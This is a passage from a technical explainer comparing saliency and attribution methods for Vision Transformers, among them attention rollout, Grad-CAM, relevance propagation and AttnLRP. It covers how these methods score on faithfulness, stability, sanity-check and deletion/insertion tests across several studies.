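High scores in the pointing game can also be misleading. On Swin-B, one of the other transformers, Grad-CAM hit the box every time, but only 51 percent of the map's total value lay inside the object's outline. A random map would score 18 percent. Nishankar and colleagues did not calculate this score for rollout, but they describe its maps as nearly flat, and a completely flat map would also score 18 percent.

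The benchmark's results on faithfulness are less conclusive. One measure, the faithfulness estimate, correlates the map's values with the changes in the model's output as the test hides 448 pixels at a time. Rollout scored −0.120, the lowest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. But Nishankar and colleagues consider this measure inconclusive because the differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). They also excluded rollout from that analysis because it works on only one of the models.

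Another measure, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture. Its average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual pictures varied far more. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). *HiLRP* (2026), a comparison of 14 methods on 10 architectures, also could not distinguish this measure from noise.

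### Why a blurred map is stable

Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16. They made three small random changes to each picture, recomputed the map after each change and recorded the largest difference, a measure called max-sensitivity.

A uniformly grey map would be perfectly stable, and so would one that always highlighted the centre. Rollout maps are close to uniform, so small shifts in value between patches hardly change the map as a whole. Rollout also combines 144 attention tables, so random fluctuations in individual heads can partly cancel. And it doesn't use the class score, so the map doesn't change in response when a slight change in the picture alters which patches support "dog". A gradient map has to change in that case, as a faithful map should.

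The other methods fit this explanation. The three with the lowest sparseness on ViT-B/16 (RISE, rollout and SmoothGrad) were also the three most stable. Nishankar and colleagues recommend rollout only when stability matters more than precise location, but stability does little to help someone who needs to know which part of the picture affected the answer.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests whether a map depends on what the model learned. It replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, either layer by layer until all are random or in one layer at a time with the others left intact, and compares the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

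Raw attention and rollout always fail part of this randomisation test because they do not use the classification head. Randomising only that head makes the model's predictions meaningless but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Randomising the query and key matrices does change the attention weights, so plain attention maps can still pass the test in some layers.

The result also depends on how one compares the maps. Suppose a map gives three patches the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and after randomisation the values are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The ranking has reversed, but the cosine similarity of the two maps is still 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that cosine similarity stayed close to 1 after randomisation for a version of rollout that uses gradients, although the patch rankings matched less closely and the most highlighted patches overlapped less. For the model's built-in explanation map,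 the cosine similarity was 0.963, while the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, which is about chance level.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task and the images, so a result on one dataset may not hold for another. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the learned parameters and still highlight the wrong patches.

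### A test that rollout passes

Rollout did much better in an inspection task. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained models to recognise patterns of defects on silicon wafers. Each input is a 64 × 64 map that marks background, working chips and defective chips. The nine labels include a cluster in the centre, a ring at the edge, a scratch and no defect pattern. Their Vision Transformer, ViT-Tiny, used 4-pixel patches and had 12 layers of 3 heads. The deletion test set pixels to zero in 20 steps, and the insertion test started from an all-zero image:

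| Ranking for ViT-Tiny | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Random order | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |

Across three separately trained versions of ViT-Tiny, the deletion score (lower is better) averaged 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for raw attention from the last layer. Tracing attention through all the layers therefore helped considerably, as it had in Abnar and Zuidema's word-deletion test. Rollout on ViT-Tiny also beat Grad-CAM on each of three other models in eight of the nine classes. It scored worst (0.593) on wafers that had no defect pattern for the map to highlight.

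This dataset suits the deletion test unusually well. The background value is zero, so setting a defective chip to zero removes the defect without adding a colour that was absent from the training images. An empty area in the middle of a wafer could still differ from those images.

The comparison with Grad-CAM may reflect how Jia and colleagues applied it more than the method itself. They applied it to ViT-Tiny's last layer, and their example map is blank. This would happen if they used the patch tokens from that layer's output, which receive no gradient because the classifier uses only the class token. Nishankar and colleagues avoided the problem by using the tokens that enter the last layer. The random order is therefore the better baseline for judging rollout, which clearly beat it.

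The wafer data also show that a stable map can fail to explain the prediction. On DenseNet121, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM often highlighted much the same corner of the wafer regardless of the defect. Its stability score, the average cosine similarity between maps after slight rotations, shifts and noise, was 0.891, higher than rollout's 0.845 on ViT-Tiny. But its deletion score in the first trained version was 0.544, slightly worse than a random order (0.508). A useful map has to move when the defect moves, and this movement lowers its stability score.

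### Where the wafer result stops holding

RISE beat rollout by a wide margin, so attention had missed much of what the model relied on. However, RISE needs 4,000 runs of the model per picture. It also has an advantage in this test, because it finds important regions the same way the deletion test removes them, by setting parts of the picture to zero.

Jia and colleagues then repeated the deletion test with a blurred copy of the removed pixels instead of zeros. The table compares each model with its usual explanation method, where lower scores are better:

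| Method and model | Zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 with added attention | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The two transformers ranked highest with zero fill and lowest with blur. Jia and colleagues suggest that a blurred cluster of defects can still be recognisable, so the model stays confident even when the map highlights the right place. That is a good reason to prefer zero fill for wafers, but ordinary photographs have no pixel value that marks an area as empty.

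Rollout did poorly even with zero fill on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of objects and materials such as transistors and carpet. The models had to label each one good or defective. On 200 defective examples, ViT-Tiny's deletion score was 0.770 with rollout, 0.857 with last-layer attention and 0.656 with RISE. Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the other three models. This part of the study used only one trained version of each of the four models. All were pretrained on ImageNet, and ViT-Tiny was the least accurate.

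Rollout nevertheless matched the hand-marked defects best, with an intersection over union of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. These scores are low partly because Jia and colleagues counted the brighter half of each map as highlighted, an area far larger than a small scratch. As with CLIP Surgery, rollout located its target fairly well but ranked the pixels poorly.

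The fill may have distorted the deletion scores here too. A black patch on a carpet could itself look like damage, and the model would then still classify the carpet as defective after the test removed the real defect. That would raise the deletion score even for a map that ranked the defect first.

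## Do gradients and relevance scores make attention maps more faithful?

The gradient of a class score $y$ with respect to an attention weight $a_j$, written $\partial y/\partial a_j$, measures how much the score would change if that weight changed slightly. Unlike an attention weight, the gradient can be negative and depends on the chosen class, such as "elephant" or "zebra".

In the earlier example with patches A, B and C, the gradient for each attention weight is the push the patch would give at a weight of 1, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the patch's contribution. The product is exact only because the example ignores everything after the head. In a full model, later layers respond nonlinearly, so the product is an estimate based on the slope at the current weights.

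Gradient rollout does this multiplication in every layer. It uses the same rule as Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method for CLIP, but with a class score instead of the match between image and caption. An earlier method by the same three researchers also passes relevance backwards through the network.

### Passing relevance backwards

Relevance is credit for the class score, which a method distributes layer by layer from the output back towards the input. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined it with gradients in five steps:

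1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through each layer, dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If an intermediate number is the sum of 3, 1 and −2, the first input gets three quarters of its relevance, the second gets one quarter and the third gets none.
3. In each attention layer, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by that weight's gradient.
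4. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the layers and read the class token's row.

The residual connection adds two vectors whose values can nearly cancel, so splitting relevance in proportion to them can produce shares far larger than the relevance being split. If one path supplies 101 and the other −100, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 would be split into 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance so that each path's total stays between zero and the amount that reached the connection. They do the same where attention weights multiply value vectors, because the ordinary rule does not preserve the total there.

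If $A_l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, $\nabla A_l$ their gradients and $R_l$ their relevance, the tables that rollout and the relevance method use for each layer are

$$\text{rollout: } I+\mathbb{E}_h[A_l],\qquad \text{relevance method: } I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^{+}\right]$$

Both methods multiply these tables from the last layer down to the first, but the relevance method replaces the attention weights with products that depend on the class. Leaving out rollout's usual halving only rescales the whole map.

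### The 2021 tests

Chefer and colleagues tested ViT-Base on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They erased between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, once starting with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines on 4,276 photographs. The table lists all scores in percent:

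| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 80.2 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 84.8 |
| Relevance method without gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 85.7 |
| Relevance method, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 | 85.3 |
| Full relevance method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 | 86.0 |

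The full method had the best score in every column, but its lead over rollout was large only for overlap, which depends on the threshold used to separate object from background in the map. It led by 1.2 points on average precision, which doesn't require a threshold.

The third row replaces the gradients with plain attention weights. On the first test, about 60 percent of the improvement over rollout remained, so relevance contributed at least as much as the gradients did. The fourth row uses relevance and gradients from one layer instead of multiplying layers together. It still beat rollout through all 12 layers on three of the four measures, which suggests that information about the class mattered more than tracing attention to the input. But the result depended on which layer was used. A version that used a single layer near the input scored 27.3 on the first test, worse than raw attention.

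These results do not hold for every Vision Transformer. In a 2026 comparison on 800 photographs, the relevance method clearly outperformed rollout on ViT-B but did worse than rollout on ViT-L.

### How AttnLRP divides the credit

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that gradient-weighted maps are too coarse and ignore evidence against the class. They left the 2021 relevance rules out of their tests because the rules had produced unstable numbers in early trials. AttnLRP uses relevance alone, keeps negative values, and needs no rollout.

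AttnLRP mainly adds rules for two operations inside an attention head that ordinary relevance rules handle badly. In one of them, the head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so AttnLRP gives each factor half the credit. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are the single numbers 2 and −1. The head's output is $1.4-0.3=1.1$. If that output has a relevance of 1.1, the first patch's weight and value get 0.7 each, and the second patch's get −0.15 each. The four shares add up to 1.1.

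The other operation is softmax. If $x_i$ is a match between a query and a key, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the match receives

$$x_i\Bigl(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr)$$

In the example, matches of 0.85 and 0 produce weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A total relevance of 0.55 reaches the softmax, but the first match receives only about 0.27 and the second receives 0. AttnLRP assigns the rest to a constant term because softmax produces positive weights even when every match is zero. It then passes the matches' relevance on to the queries and keys, so whatever made the head attend to a patch gets some credit.

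The way the formula divides the total between patches is partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to both matches doesn't change the attention weights or the output, but it changes the formula's results from 0.27 and 0 to about 0.58 and −0.31.

Relevance scores and gradients are also closely related. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), one can compute AttnLRP relevance scores by multiplying gradients by inputs, after changing how gradients pass through products, normalisation and activation functions.

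### Which part of AttnLRP helps?

Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of ImageNet photographs in both orders and measured the area between the two curves for ViT-B/16, where a larger area is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP with noise reduction | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Gradient rollout | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP without noise reduction | 2.53 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
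| Random | 0.01 |

AttnLRP did better than KernelSHAP with a small fraction of the computation, because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered copies of each picture. CP-LRP, a simpler predecessor of AttnLRP, treats the attention weights as fixed. It therefore passes no relevance through them, and the softmax rule does not apply, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains.

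CP-LRP nearly matched AttnLRP once both used the same noise reduction, so the new attention rules added little on this model. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax step in standard Vision Transformers when speed matters. Most of the improvement came from the noise reduction, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. A setting called $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight they get. With contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the plain rule divides a relevance of 1 into 1.5, 0.5 and −1. With $\gamma=1$, the shares become 1, 0.33 and −0.33, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach the 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of the positive-only rule. Reducing noise this way also weakens negative evidence, and users have to tune $\gamma$ to the model and the data.

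*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, including Chefer and Wolf, 2025) also points out that earlier relevance methods for transformers give no credit to the vectors that mark each token's position, so some of the relevance is lost.

A later comparison contradicts AttnLRP's large lead. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, tested eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On ViT-Base, AttnLRP's insertion score minus its deletion score was between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on the fill, and the 2021 relevance method's was 0.29. In the pointing game, AttnLRP found the object 48 percent of the time and the older method 77 percent. Nishankar and colleagues had measured 83 percent for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16. The two studies used different photographs, but a gap that large probably also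 reflects different settings or software.

### Weighting heads and skipping layers

Several newer methods keep rollout's structure and use gradients to determine which heads, layers or patches matter. *GMAR* (2025) weights each head in the average by the summed size of its gradients. In the paper's own test, on a ViT-L trained for small images, this lowered rollout's deletion score from 12.17 to 10.62 and raised its insertion score from 11.97 to 12.15. Grad-CAM still had the best deletion score, 10.09.

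GMAR weights heads by importance, but it ignores the sign of the gradient and applies each weight to a head's whole attention table. It therefore cannot brighten the elephant and darken the zebra within one head. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. GMAR, which they had also developed, ranked the patches in almost the same order for both classes, with a class sensitivity of 0.000.

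Their newer method, decision-aware propagation, first computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescales it from 0 to 1. If $d_j$ is patch $j$'s value on that map and $\tilde A_{ij}$ is rollout's entry for tokens $i$ and $j$, each layer uses

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k \tilde A_{ik}\,d_k}$$

The class token always has a value of 1. A patch with a Grad-CAM value of 0 stays dark however much attention it receives. The scores below come from the 800 photographs mentioned earlier, which Jo and colleagues drew from the ImageNet training set:

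| Method | ViT-B deletion (lower is better) | ViT-B insertion (higher is better) | ViT-L deletion | ViT-L insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.564 | 0.694 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.565 | 0.686 |
| Relevance method (2021) | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.609 | 0.632 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.383 | 0.795 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.398 | 0.798 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.343 | 0.805 |

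GMAR's advantage over rollout disappeared here. Decision-aware propagation easily beat rollout, but it was barely better than the Grad-CAM map it starts from, and its deletion score was slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. On the smallest model, ViT-T, even plain rollout beat decision-aware propagation on both tests.

Jo and colleagues also tried applying the Grad-CAM values only once, after an ordinary rollout. They kept the top tenth of the patches, blacked out the rest and measured what share of the class probability remained. On ViT-B, the share was 62.9 percent with this shortcut and 63.3 percent with the full method, so guiding the attention through every layer barely improved the choice of patches.

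*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attention by gradients, weights the heads by gradient size and adds up the layers instead of multiplying them. Following Mehri's SkipPLUS, it also leaves out the early layers, whose maps Ali and colleagues consider noisy. It starts from the layer that gives the best insertion or deletion score on a separate set of images.

FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation on all five datasets that Ali and colleagues tested, but four of its five scores were between 0.03 and 0.07, and Nishankar and colleagues could not reliably distinguish methods with this measure. Ali and colleagues also describe FocusViT's maps as sparser than those of other methods, but its maps had the lowest sparseness score on every dataset, which normally means they were the most spread out.

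The printed formula uses the gradient of a loss rather than of the class score. An ordinary training loss falls as the score for the correct class rises, so keeping only positive products would select the attention that counts against that class, unless the software reverses the sign.

Buratti and colleagues' method, GradSkip, estimates the balance between attention and the residual connection separately for each layer and image, whereas rollout assumes that every token keeps half its earlier content. GradSkip also favors heads with large gradients and concentrated attention. On ViT-Base, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.44 to 0.45, compared with 0.29 for the 2021 relevance method, and it used less than a fifth of that method's computation.

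That result depends heavily on the threshold below which GradSkip ignores a head's gradient. With a grey fill, GradSkip scored 0.45 at a threshold of 0.25, but 0.37 at 0 and 0.38 at 0.5, both below the best competing method's 0.43. Buratti and colleagues chose the threshold using the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test photographs, so the reported lead may be too large.

### What happens without class information

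Most of these comparisons cannot show why a gradient method scores higher. It may trace information through the model better, or it may score higher only because it is given the class that the test will measure. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using a Vision Transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant.

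They computed each gradient method's map in the usual way and then made a second version that averaged the maps for all three classes. The second version still uses gradients but no longer favours one class, so it is a fairer match for plain attention. In the tests below, they removed patches by blocking all attention to them:

| Method | Deletion, one class (lower is better) | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class (higher is better) | Insertion, averaged |
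|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Plain rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Random | – | 0.512 | – | 0.505 |

Gradient rollout's deletion score was much better than plain rollout's, 0.336 against 0.413, but the averaged version fell back to 0.409. On insertion, averaging left it behind plain rollout. Its advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the class, and there is little sign that gradients improved the tracing itself. Averaging made no difference to GMAR, which fits its lack of class sensitivity. (A second table in the paper gives GMAR a deletion score of 0.412 for the same test, about equal to plain rollout.)

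The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Poolpol and colleagues also used absolute gradients for the averaged maps instead of removing negative values as usual. Some of the loss could come from treating evidence against a class as evidence for it.

The ranking also changed with the method of removing patches. Gradient rollout and Grad-CAM tied when patches were removed by blocking attention. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when patches were replaced with white or the scan's lowest intensity, and gradient rollout was slightly ahead when they were replaced with black. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355, so someone who ran only that version would have concluded that none of the maps was much use.

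The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the 116 test scans, and the methods may rank differently on a better model. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe a weak model as faithfully as a strong one, which is true by definition but doesn't guarantee the same ranking.

Results on other medical images are also mixed. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Barekatain and Glocker compared gradient rollout with Grad-CAM on blood cells and breast ultrasound. They write that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but their tables show that gradient rollout did better on deletion for two of the four models, ViT and Swin, on both datasets. For ViT on blood cells, gradient rollout scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.60 (lower is better).

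### What gradients don't fix

A gradient measures only the effect of a small change from the model's current state. Suppose the "dog" score rises with the total attention on the dog until that attention reaches 0.5, then levels off. If the dog's patches receive 0.8, a slight change has no effect, so their gradients are zero and the map is dark there, even though blocking all attention to the dog would ruin the score. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that both gradient methods and methods that alter the picture often fail to isolate the causal effect of an individual patch's internal representation. They point out that class evidence forms as patches interact across layers.

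Evidence against the class usually disappears too, because the 2021 relevance method, FocusViT and gradient rollout all set negative products to zero. GradSkip starts from absolute values, so a patch can be bright whether it supported or opposed the class. AttnLRP keeps the sign, but its noise reduction weakens the evidence against the class.

A map can also be computed for a specific class but hardly change when the class changes. In Jo and colleagues' test on ViT-B, the 2021 relevance method had a class sensitivity of only 0.027, compared with 0.262 for Grad-CAM. The test compared the model's top two classes, which may often have been similar animals, but a user who wants to know why the model preferred one dog breed to another would see nearly the same map for both.

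Rollout-based methods produce only one value per patch. Relevance methods can score individual pixels, but *DAVE* (2026) warns that splitting the image into patches and routing information through attention often create artificial patterns in pixel-level maps. According to *DAVE*, many methods stay at the patch level for this reason.

Most of the favourable scores also come from the people who developed the method, and who chose the competing methods, the settings and the tests. Small choices can affect the scores, as GradSkip's threshold and the black patches in the MRI study show. Two studies, one by Poolpol and colleagues and one by Barekatain and Glocker, tested only other people's heatmap methods. In both, Grad-CAM, which uses no attention weights as such, did about as well as gradient rollout or better on most measures.
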